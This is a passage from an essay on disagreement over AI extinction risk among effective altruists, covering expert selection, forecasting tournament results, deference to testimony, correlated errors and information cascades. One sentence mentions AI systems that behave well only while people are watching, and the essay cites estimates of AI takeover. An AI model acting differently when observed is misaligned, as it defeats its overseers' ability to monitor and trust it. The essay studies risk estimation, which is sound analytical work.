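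Alexander is the clearest case of someone changing his mind because of trust alone, since he moved towards the views of people whose arguments he thought were bad. In the tournament, the eight-week discussion and the Harvard event, people heard reasons and opinions together, so it is hard to tell from the results which of the two influenced them. Separating the two effects would require an experiment that shows some people only an estimate and its source, and others only the reasons.

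## Who should count as an expert on AI extinction?

Anyone who moves their estimate towards other people's has to decide whose opinions to give weight to. On most subjects, they can look for people who know the field, have studied the exact question and have been right about similar questions before. Nobody has all three qualifications for human extinction caused by AI. AI researchers know the technology, AI safety specialists have studied the danger, and superforecasters have a record of accurate predictions on other subjects.

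### What each group knows

AI researchers understand how the systems work and what they can't yet do. They are also a large group that wasn't selected for its views on extinction. But whether AI kills everyone depends partly on how governments respond to early accidents and whether people in remote places could survive, and training neural networks teaches little about either. Gregory Lewis mentions a similar case in *In defence of epistemic modesty*. Astronomers looked like the natural experts on whether space travel was feasible. They agreed with the early rocket scientists about the acceleration a spacecraft would need, but had no special knowledge of whether anyone could produce it.

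AI safety specialists have worked on questions that most AI researchers never study, such as whether a system might behave well only while people are watching. But people who thought the danger small had less reason to enter the field. Lewis raises the same problem about philosophers of religion, who believe in God far more often than other philosophers do. Studying the arguments may have convinced some of them, but believers are also more likely to take up the subject, so Lewis largely discounts their support.

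The effect can be large even if nobody reasons badly. Suppose 1,000 people study the arguments about AI, and 900 put the chance of extinction at 1% while 100 put it at 30%. Their average is 3.9%. If one in a hundred of the less worried group and three in ten of the more worried group then take jobs in AI safety, the field will have 9 people at 1% and 30 at 30%, for an average of about 23%. That is six times the average among everyone who studied the question. The specialists may still be right, since the 100 may have understood the arguments better than the 900, but their average isn't a neutral measure of how strong the arguments are.

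*Red teaming existential risk from AI* cites the psychologist Philip Tetlock's finding that experts consistently overestimate risks from their own field, which is another reason for caution. It also notes that forecasts for longer periods are much less accurate, which counts against superforecasters too.

Superforecasters have shown that they can assign sensible probabilities to uncertain events, and few of those in the 2022 tournament had ties to effective altruism. But the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, says their record covers short time horizons. Even waiting until 2100 would hardly show whether they were right about extinction. They gave about a 99.6% chance that AI won't have caused human extinction by then, and the tournament's AI experts gave 97%. If it hasn't, the result will favour the superforecasters by a ratio of only 1.03 to 1.

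### How well did they predict AI progress?

The tournament also included short-run questions, and by mid-2025 the answers to 38 of its 172 questions were known. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities participants gave to the actual outcomes of four questions about AI.

| What happened | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
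| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. If someone had thought the groups equally likely to have the better picture of AI progress, the Olympiad result alone should move her to odds of nearly 4 to 1 in favour of the experts, because they had given it nearly four times the probability. Multiplying the ratios for all four results gives about 65 to 1, but this overstates the evidence, because all four happened for the same reason, that language models improved faster than most people expected. Together they may be little stronger as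 evidence than one of them alone.

AI has kept improving since then, and by late 2026 Olympiad problems are well within its abilities. This progress makes one of the superforecasters' unresolved forecasts from the tournament look doubtful. They gave a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, while the experts gave 9%.

The results on climate technology reflect less well on the experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median forecast was 0.32 million among superforecasters and 0.60 million among experts. Experts also made a larger error on the price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, because they expected it to fall more than it did. In all these examples, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did. That habit would look like insight only in a field that was speeding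 up, but different experts answered the AI and climate questions, so they may not share it.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did far better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat a simple rule that extends the current trend. That rule can't settle the dispute about extinction, because its forecast depends on whether one extends the years of growth in AI capabilities or humanity's survival so far.

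The Forecasting Research Institute also checked whether the most accurate participants tended to give higher or lower estimates of long-run risk. The correlations were all close to zero. This is a weak test, since there were only 38 questions and the groups had performed so similarly, but it gives no support to claims that better forecasters favour either high or low estimates.

### Why speed isn't enough

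The resolved AI questions were about benchmarks and other measures of progress. They didn't test anyone's judgement on whether developers can control advanced systems or whether a system out of control would kill everyone, and someone who predicts AI progress accurately could still be wrong about both.

Beliefs about how fast AI will advance can make little difference to estimates of the risk. The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's eight-week discussion gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all important mental work by 2100, but only a 0.12% chance of an existential catastrophe. If they became certain that AI would outperform humans by then and changed their minds about nothing else, the 0.12% would rise only to about 0.13%.

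Speed could also matter in a way this calculation leaves out, because people would have 60 fewer years to learn how to control such systems if they arrived in 2030 rather than 2090. The experts on the LEAP panel thought a catastrophe by 2100 was five times as likely under rapid progress as under slow progress. If the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction assumed slow progress, applying that ratio would raise it to 1.9%. That is more than halfway to the 3% from the tournament's AI experts, but far below many AI safety specialists' estimates. This correction is probably too large, because the superforecasters must already have given some weight to rapid progress.

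### How much to defer at all

Lewis thinks effective altruists trust their own judgement too much. He recommends finding the plausible experts on a question and believing what they agree on. If they disagree, he thinks one should have little confidence in any answer. He would count a person's own opinion as just one more, weighted by how well informed she is.

The main argument for averaging many people's estimates is that their errors tend to cancel out. If 100 people guess the number of sweets in a jar and their errors are independent, the average is typically off by a tenth as much as a single guess. But estimates of AI risk may not be independent, since many people in the field read the same few writers. If any two people's errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging 100 estimates reduces the typical error by only about 30%, because averaging can't remove a mistake they share.

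The rule also gives little guidance when experts disagree widely. Suppose superforecasters say 0.4%, specialists say 25%, and someone trusts them equally. The ordinary average is about 13%, roughly four times the geometric mean (the square root of the two numbers multiplied together), which is about 3%. Lewis admits that simple averaging isn't quite the right method and leaves the details to future work.

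In a comment on Lewis's *In defence of epistemic modesty*, the researcher Carl Shulman objected that working out who the experts are often requires knowledge of the subject itself. An effective altruist can't choose between AI researchers and superforecasters without some idea of whether extinction depends mostly on technology or on how societies respond, and to form that idea she has to weigh the arguments herself. Another objection is that most philosophers who study disagreement reject rules as strict as Lewis's, so a modest person should apparently defer to them and give up the rule. Lewis replies that one should be modest about everything except modesty, though he admits this is inelegant.

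He also thinks effective altruists dismiss outside experts too easily while deferring heavily to a few "thought leaders" of their own. But he credits the rationalist community, which many of those leaders come from, with "one big win", which was on AI.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher in the movement, accepts that people have to defer to others on most subjects and asks when this goes wrong. He worries about people trusting the wrong person, and about long chains in which each person relies on someone who relies on someone else. The reasons get lost, and if the person at the start changes her mind, those at the end may not hear for years. He also distinguishes deferring to someone because they know better from deferring because they are in charge. For example, a new employee at an AI safety organisation may plan her work on the assumption that AI takeover is 30% likely because her manager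 does. If she forgets why she adopted the figure, she may later report it as her own belief. Cotton-Barratt would like people to feel free to work on plans they don't fully believe in, so that nobody needs to pressure them to agree.

Joey Savoie, who co-founded the charity incubator Charity Entrepreneurship, thinks effective altruists defer too much. A member of the movement had argued that critics on the forum should more often assume that experienced people had already considered their objections. Savoie replied that people overestimate how much careful research lies behind the movement's views. He also thinks the hours someone has spent on a question are a poor guide to whether to defer to them, because an institute may hire people who already share its outlook. He is happy to defer to a doctor about a scan, but less so on questions such as how much animals matter, where the supposed expert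 may just have different values.

Savoie also points out that experienced people advised against starting several organisations that he thinks have done a great deal of good, including his own. This is a good argument for trying unpopular projects, since one large success can make up for many failures, but a weaker one for holding unpopular beliefs. Someone who gives extinction a 2% chance when everyone around her says 20% gains nothing by disagreeing unless her estimate is more accurate. Lewis allows for this difference by accepting that people can pursue an unusual theory while admitting that it is probably wrong.

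One economist in the movement used to think that when experts disagree, effective altruists have no more reason to trust each other than to trust anyone else. If they trust each other more, he argued, they risk becoming an echo chamber, like the environmentalists who think nuclear power is more dangerous than most experts do. He now thinks that how much they should trust each other depends on how they came to their beliefs. If members started with ordinary views and changed them after doing research, outsiders may not know about that research, and someone who knows about it can reasonably move towards the members' view. If members held the unusual view from the start, someone who knows that should move away from it.

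On this test, he would give effective altruists' views on AI risk only slightly more weight than other people's. Many were worried before anyone had done much research, and later arrivals who found the idea crazy tended to leave. He would give significantly more weight to their views on whether AI could cause explosive economic growth, because he thinks research persuaded most of those who hold them. The distinction is useful, but applying it takes inside knowledge of how people came to their beliefs, and members may remember their own history too favorably.

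### Thorstad's criticism of the evidence

David Thorstad, whose very low estimate for Carlsmith's argument appeared earlier, thinks the evidence for high estimates is thin, whoever gives them. In *Epistemics*, Thorstad (2023) says that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, and that the claim that existential risk is high is extraordinary.

His main examples aren't about AI. In one, Yudkowsky declared after reading economics blogs that the Bank of Japan's tight monetary policy had cost the country trillions of dollars. Yudkowsky later said that growth after the policy changed had proved him right, but official figures show no clear change in the trend. The blogger Yudkowsky had relied on agreed that the old policy did harm but thought "trillions" excessive. Like Garfinkel's list of failed predictions, this example is a reason to distrust Yudkowsky's confidence, but it provides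 little evidence about AI.

Thorstad's complaint about how effective altruists publish is more relevant. In *Epistemics part 1 introduction*, from the same year, he notes that much of their work appears on blogs and forums or in reports by funders, without independent reviewers who can reject it. Authors then cite each other, which can create a false sense of consensus. Funders may also unintentionally favour research that agrees with them. This money also pays for criticism, which is some evidence against such bias. Thorstad says that a funder over which people like Yudkowsky have influence supported his own paper on power-seeking AI.

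In *David Thorstad*, an episode of their bioethics podcast, Pierson and Gibert asked Thorstad what makes a claim extraordinary. He said he just meant that it was implausible, and that the dispute then depends mostly on what people believed at the start. To reach a credence of 10%, someone who starts at 0.1% needs evidence about 110 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, while someone who starts at 5% needs evidence only about twice as likely. Two people can therefore agree on how strong an argument is and still disagree about whether it justifies a 10% estimate.

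A comment under *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* suggests a further difference, which is that people like Thorstad doubt that abstract arguments provide much evidence without more direct data.

One reply from effective altruists is that the claim may not be extraordinary among people who know the technology, since the median AI researcher gives 5% to extinction or permanent disempowerment. This is a good defence of estimates of a few per cent, but not of much higher ones. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* is sceptical of all such estimates, but concedes that by the time anyone has concrete evidence of an existential risk, it may be too late to act.

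Pierson and Gibert also told Thorstad that effective altruists had warned about pandemics before COVID-19, and about AI before most people worried about it. He compares the search for true but strange claims to looking for a needle in a haystack, and thinks people easily mistake hay for a needle. Effective altruists' record suggests they are better at identifying such claims than he allows. But COVID-19 came nowhere near causing extinction, so it supports their warning that a pandemic was coming, not their estimates of existential risk.

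The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell replies that inconclusive arguments can still justify a credence of 1%, and that 1% is enough to act on when the stakes are this high. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* argues that reducing the risk remains hugely important even if Thorstad is partly right. These replies may justify the movement's spending, but they don't support an estimate as high as 25%.

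### Dismissing the critics

Effective altruists can also go wrong by deciding in advance that people who disagree don't count. Some say they can safely trust Yudkowsky over Mark Zuckerberg because Zuckerberg hasn't engaged with the arguments. The economist who worried about echo chambers answers that Zuckerberg's doubt is evidence too, because he knows people like Yudkowsky are alarmed and still isn't persuaded. Similarly, Sikh scholars know the arguments about Sikhism better than anyone, but they should still learn something from how few outsiders find it plausible enough to study.

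Suppose ten people carefully examine the argument that AI could cause human extinction, and five put the probability at 1% while five put it at 30%. The average is 15.5%. If effective altruists treat a low estimate as a sign that someone hasn't understood the argument, they will count only the five higher estimates and arrive at 30%, however many more people give low ones.

Lewis suggests asking "How are you better?" before dismissing experts. An effective altruist who ignores AI researchers because they aren't trained forecasters should check whether she is one herself. If she ignores them because they have a financial interest in AI, she should remember that an AI safety specialist's career also depends on how serious the danger seems. Such faults may justify giving a group's views less weight, but they rarely justify ignoring them.

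Academic philosophers make the same mistake in reverse. Thorstad reports that leading journals most often reject his criticisms of effective altruism because editors or referees find the views he criticises too poor to deserve comment. He told Pierson and Gibert that colleagues see his work as debunking conspiracy theories, useful to the public but not the kind of work that wins tenure. Thorstad himself won't answer forum posts in journals, and many of the arguments for AI risk appear only on forums. An effective altruist who searches the journals for a refutation may therefore find very little, even if most philosophers think the arguments are bad.

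## How much of the spread can be put down to testimony?

How much people rely on testimony doesn't determine how much of their disagreement it explains. If every effective altruist took their credence in extinction from one writer who says 10%, all their beliefs would rest on testimony, but there would be no disagreement to explain. If they all ignored each other and worked through the arguments alone, their answers might range from 1% to 90%, and testimony would explain none of that spread. Clarke's 2022 survey shows that many forum users defer to somebody, but it doesn't show whether that is why they disagree.

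Testimony can narrow disagreement or widen it. Suppose two people, each reasoning independently, put the risk of extinction at 5% and 45%. If both move halfway towards a colleague's estimate of 25%, they end up at 15% and 35%, and the gap between them shrinks from 40 points to 20. If instead the first moves halfway towards a friend's estimate of 1%, and the second halfway towards a different friend's estimate of 85%, they end up at 3% and 65%, and the gap grows to 62 points.

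### Splitting the variance

Statisticians can measure how much of the spread lies between people who trust different sources. They work with the variance, which is the standard deviation squared. Call everyone who relies mainly on the same source a following. Then

total variance = variance of the followings' averages + average variance within a following

where larger followings count for more.

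In an invented example, half of a group follows a source who says 10%, and their own answers average 10%. The other half follows a source who says 50%, and their answers average 50%. Within each half, the standard deviation is 10 percentage points, so the variance is 10² = 100. Each half's average is 20 points from the overall average of 30%, so the variance between the halves is 20² = 400. The total variance is 500, and the difference between the halves accounts for 80% of it.

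The standard deviation for the whole group is the square root of 500, or about 22 points. That is close to the 24 points at the February 2026 summit, but it doesn't show that the summit's guests were divided in this way, because people who follow nobody could have the same standard deviation.

The 80% also depends on how researchers group people by source. If everyone named a different source, each following would have one member and therefore no variance, so the formula would put 100% of the spread between followings. This would be a problem with answers like those in Clarke's survey, where some sources had only one follower.

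The 80% also leaves out some of the effect of testimony. Suppose two people both have an independent impression of 2% and follow a source that says 50%. If one moves a quarter of the way towards the source's estimate and the other moves three-quarters, they will say 14% and 38%. They would agree without the source, but the formula counts their disagreement as variance within a following.

### Choosing a source you already agree with

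A more serious problem is that people choose whom to trust. Someone who already thinks AI is very dangerous is more likely to read Yudkowsky and find him sensible. Suppose that, before hearing of their sources, the worried half of the invented group already averaged 50% and the other half 10%. Trust would then have caused none of the gap, but 80% of the variance in the survey would still be between people who trust different sources.

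*Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) uses a question parents ask to illustrate the difficulty: if your friend jumped off a bridge, would you jump too? A boy might say yes because his friend would inspire him, because they became friends through a shared love of jumping off bridges, or because they are both on a bridge that is falling down.

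"Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies" proves that researchers generally can't separate the influence of friends from the tendency of similar people to become friends just by observing them, if some unmeasured trait affects both whom people befriend and what they do. A friend's past behaviour is a clue to the friend's hidden trait. Because friends tend to be alike, it is also a clue to a person's own trait, so it helps predict what that person will do even if the friend has no effect on them.

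Following people over time doesn't remove the problem. An effective altruist might start reading a pessimistic writer one year and become more worried the next. The writer may have persuaded her, or the temperament that drew her to the writer may also have made her react strongly to that year's AI news. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) adds that people with social ties often share surroundings. Members of a local group might all become more worried after seeing the same demonstration of a new system.

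Thousands of people read Yudkowsky, and he has never heard of most of them. Even if his past views predict theirs better than theirs predict his, that doesn't establish that he influenced them. Shalizi and Thomas found the same kind of asymmetry in a simulated network where nobody influenced anybody. It can arise when the people whom others look to differ systematically from those who look to them.

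One solution is to measure the trait that makes people choose their sources. For AI risk, people's estimates from before they chose would be a good substitute for that trait. Suppose the two halves of the invented group had started with averages of 20% and 40%. Trust would then have widened the gap from 20 points to 40, and we could attribute half of the final gap to it. Nobody seems to have collected such earlier estimates from effective altruists.

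### What 59 answers are worth

Shared sources also reduce how much a poll can tell us about the danger itself. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources carries only as much information as a smaller number of independent ones. If *n* people's errors are typically the same size, and the errors of any two people have a correlation of *r*, then

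effective number of independent answers = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Averaging *m* independent estimates divides the variance of the error, a measure of how far off the average is likely to be, by *m*. If the errors have correlation *r*, averaging *n* estimates multiplies the variance by (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. Setting this factor equal to 1/*m* and solving for *m* gives the formula.

The summit poll had 59 answers. If we assume *r* was 0.3, they carried as much information as 59/18.4, or about three, independent answers. The table shows how much this result depends on *r*, and also includes the 1,321 AI researchers who answered one version of the extinction question in 2023.

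| Assumed correlation | 59 answers are worth | 1,321 answers are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 1,321 |
| 0.05 | 15 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 8.7 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

The effective number of independent answers can't exceed 1/*r*, where *r* is the correlation between answers, however many people respond. At a correlation of 0.3 the limit is about 3.3, so inviting another thousand guests to the summit would have added almost no information. A small group of people who think independently can therefore be more informative than a large group who have read the same essays.

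We don't know the value of *r*, and we can't work it out from a single poll. If everyone's answer is 10 points too high because of a shared mistake, the answers look the same as they would if the true risk were 10 points higher. Researchers would need many questions with known answers to see whether the same people tend to be wrong together.

Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, find that experts' judgements agree largely because they rely on overlapping information. They list correlations measured in other fields: 0.60 among managers forecasting a magazine's advertising, 0.76–0.79 in medicine, and 0.82–0.96 in economic modelling. We can't put these directly into the formula because they are correlations between judgements, not errors, and two forecasters who were always right would agree perfectly without sharing any errors.

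Correlations are lower in education research. Students in the same seminar group tend to have similar results, and researchers correct for this with the same expression, 1 + (*n* − 1)*r*. According to *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*, most of these correlations lie between 0 and 0.20. At 0.20, the summit poll would carry about as much information as five independent answers.

INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, warns that ten similar experts may offer no more information than two or three independent ones, and that the small spread of their forecasts can make a question look more settled than it is. So if effective altruists' estimates converged over the next few years, that alone wouldn't show that they were becoming more accurate.

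The correction for shared errors matters only when someone uses the summit's average as evidence of how dangerous AI is, not as a record of what the guests believe. It does not correct for the selection effect in the guest list.

### Hearing the same forecast twice

An effective altruist who hears the same estimate from several friends has to decide how much weight to give each repetition. Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2025), in *The problem of dependency*, give a numerical example. You think there is a 50% chance of a storm tomorrow. Your friend Alex, who is fairly reliable, tells you he expects one, and your estimate should rise to 68%. Then Jessie tells you the same. Your estimate should now rise to 82% if she saw a different weather report from Alex's, but only to 76% if they both saw the same one.

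Even if Jessie and Alex saw the same weather report, Jessie's testimony adds something, because you can be surer that Alex read the report correctly. But weather reports in this example are right only 80% of the time, so if all your friends saw the same one, your confidence should never go above 80%, however many of them you ask. If you wrongly treat ten friends as independent, your confidence will go above 99.9%.

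Effective altruists can make this mistake with published estimates as well as with those of friends. For example, a reader might count both Ord's figure and the 2016 survey of AI researchers that he partly relied on. Clarke recommends asking people where their numbers come from, which could prevent some of these mistakes.

That advice has limits. Suppose you hear only from Danny, who has talked to Alex and Jessie. How much his opinion is worth depends on whether he noticed that they had seen the same report and adjusted for it. Pilditch and colleagues argue that you can't work this out with the standard mathematical tools, even in a network this small, because you have to supply the answer as one of the inputs. In real life you also wouldn't know who had talked to whom. An effective altruist whose sense of the risk comes from years of conversation can't calculate how many separate judgements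 went into it.

### How a crowd can follow two people

Double counting makes people too confident, and an information cascade can stop a group from learning anything new. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) defines a cascade as a situation in which the best choice for a person, or for several in a row, doesn't depend on their own private information.

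In a simple model, effective altruists decide one after another whether to work on AI safety. Each has some private evidence about whether it is worthwhile, and sees what earlier people chose but not why. Ann's evidence is favourable, so she joins. Bob can infer what her evidence was. If his own is favourable he joins too, and if it is unfavourable the two cancel out and he tosses a coin. If he joins, Carol knows that Ann had favourable evidence and that Bob probably did, so she should join even if her own is unfavourable. The next person therefore can't infer Carol's evidence from her choice and faces the same decision she did, as does everyone afterwards.

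Suppose two possibilities are equally likely at the start, and each person's evidence points to the right one 60% of the time. The crowd then has about a 37% chance of settling on the wrong one, hardly better than the 40% chance that one person would be wrong alone. If 100 people had shared their evidence, most of it would have pointed the right way about 97% of the time.

Cascades also happen in real life. Bikhchandani and colleagues mention patients who turn down good donor kidneys because earlier patients in the queue refused them. They also stress that a little new information can reverse a cascade, because hundreds of people may be relying on the evidence of two.

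The model fits career choices better than probabilities, because "I think it's 12%" can reveal much more about how sure someone is than "I joined" does. Effective altruists who publish their independent impressions give later readers information that Carol lacked. At least one forum user says they usually state probabilities closer to their own impression than to their final view, to avoid cascades, though they find the two hard to separate.

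Cascades also push people towards the same choice, so they explain agreement better than spread. To explain a group divided between 10% and 50%, we would need at least two cascades among people who mostly listen to different crowds. Even without a full cascade, people who see each other's predictions tend to give more similar answers, and *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (2014) notes that this can make the group's combined judgement less accurate.

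### Disagreement without deference

Some of the spread comes from people answering different questions. *Will AI end everything?*, a talk at an effective altruism conference, begins by separating two things that people often mean when they discuss the risk. Suppose everyone in a group accepts Shlegeris's 35% for takeover and the 9% for extinction that follows from Greenblatt's guess. If half of them answer about takeover and half about extinction, their answers have a standard deviation of 13 points, more than half of the summit's 24, even though they all agree on both probabilities.

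People also judge the same argument differently. Carlsmith's reviewers gave total probabilities ranging from about one in five million to more than 77%. Differences in definition can't explain much of that range. Trust in other people's opinions may explain some of it, but several reviewers gave detailed reasons for rejecting particular steps in the argument.

Selection effects can also operate on arguments, not just on people. Sempere (2023), in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, points out that a small, intelligent community has spent years producing arguments that AI is dangerous, and no community has put the same effort into finding counterarguments. One of Sempere's fellow forecasters compares this to Christian apologetics, where full-time defenders outnumber full-time critics and so have an answer ready for every common objection.

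An invented example shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose there are ten arguments for danger and ten against, and each argument for should multiply a person's odds by 1.5, while each argument against should divide them by 1.5. The community has found nine of the arguments for and three of those against. A newcomer who starts at 5% and weighs all twelve fairly will end up at about 37%. If she had seen all twenty, she would have ended up at 5%. She hasn't deferred to anyone in Clarke's sense, and her reasoning is sound, but she disagrees with outsiders because of which arguments she heard.

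A commenter replied that effective altruists search for flaws in their own arguments much more than apologists do. The commenter also thought the debate was old enough for both sides to have found the main arguments, so the thousandth new one would matter far less than the tenth. The second reply gives some reason to doubt that a decisive objection is still missing, but it is weaker where new AI systems keep giving people new things to argue about.

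Sempere also notices that people often become more worried after they move to the San Francisco Bay Area, and suspects social pressure. He argues that taking people away from their usual surroundings makes them more likely to adopt their hosts' beliefs, whether or not those are true. He offers no figures for this, and people who move there may also hear better arguments, or may have moved because they were already becoming worried. He takes the danger seriously, putting the chance of doom at around 10%, but objects to estimates of 70% or 80% and above.

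Someone who works at 80,000 Hours said in the comments that they "defer at a discount". They find the arguments of the most worried experts persuasive, then lower their estimate because of problems like those Sempere describes, and end up near 5%. They noted that lowering estimates this way could tempt worried people to exaggerate. Another commenter suspected that many people say 5% when they mean "can't rule it out". The commenter would expect answers to such an uncertain question to differ by factors of hundreds or thousands, but hardly anyone says 0.1%. If that is right, surveys understate how much people disagree, because people with very different views give the same respectable number.

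### The survey nobody has run

To measure how much of the spread comes from testimony, researchers need a dataset with each person's credence, independent impression and sources. Nobody seems to have collected all three. The summit's organisers recorded credences but not sources, and Clarke's data on sources doesn't include credences.

A better survey would ask how likely AI is to kill all humans by a fixed date. Each person would give a final credence and an independent impression, name the people they rely on, and say roughly how much weight they give each one. If the final credences had a higher variance than the independent impressions, deference would have increased the disagreement, and if they had a lower variance, it would have reduced it. Researchers could also see whether people who follow different sources already differed in their independent impressions.

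They should sample ordinary members and AI safety specialists separately, and ask the most popular sources whom they rely on. The survey needn't be huge. If answers were as spread out as those at the summit, a random sample of 50 followers of one source would estimate the average among all its followers with a typical error of about 3 points. About 1,850 people rated causes in the 2024 EA Survey, which is probably enough to cover the main sources among ordinary members.

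Asking people for their independent impressions would be unreliable, because they often can't tell how far their views are their own. An experiment proposed in the comments under *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* partly avoids this problem. Researchers would ask effective altruists for their credence in a claim, show them somebody else's, and then ask again. The other person could be an expert on the subject, a professor in a different field, or a layperson inside or outside the movement.

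The commenter suggested comparing people's answers with an ideal rule, at least for claims on which they had no earlier evidence. Under this rule, you multiply your own odds by the other person's. Someone at 20% (odds of 1 to 4) who meets an expert also at 20% should then drop to odds of 1 to 16, or about 6%. That makes sense if the expert started at 50% and found evidence against the claim. If the expert instead started at 1% and rose to 20% because of separate evidence, the first person should rise to about 86%. If both had seen the same evidence, the first person should stay at 20%. There is no agreed starting point for extinction, so we can't use the rule to work out who is deferring too much.

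The experiment would still be useful without an ideal answer. Researchers could show everyone the same number and randomly vary only its stated source. If the average estimate rose from 20% to 32% among people told that an AI safety specialist had said 50%, but only to 23% among those told that a layperson had, the 9-point difference would be the effect of trusting the specialist more. Researchers could also ask another group twice without showing them a number, to measure how much answers change just from being asked again.

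The researchers would do better to show participants estimates they haven't seen, such as a well-known specialist's unpublished answer to a new question. Most effective altruists already know roughly what Yudkowsky thinks, so showing them his estimate might change nothing even if their own estimates depend heavily on his.
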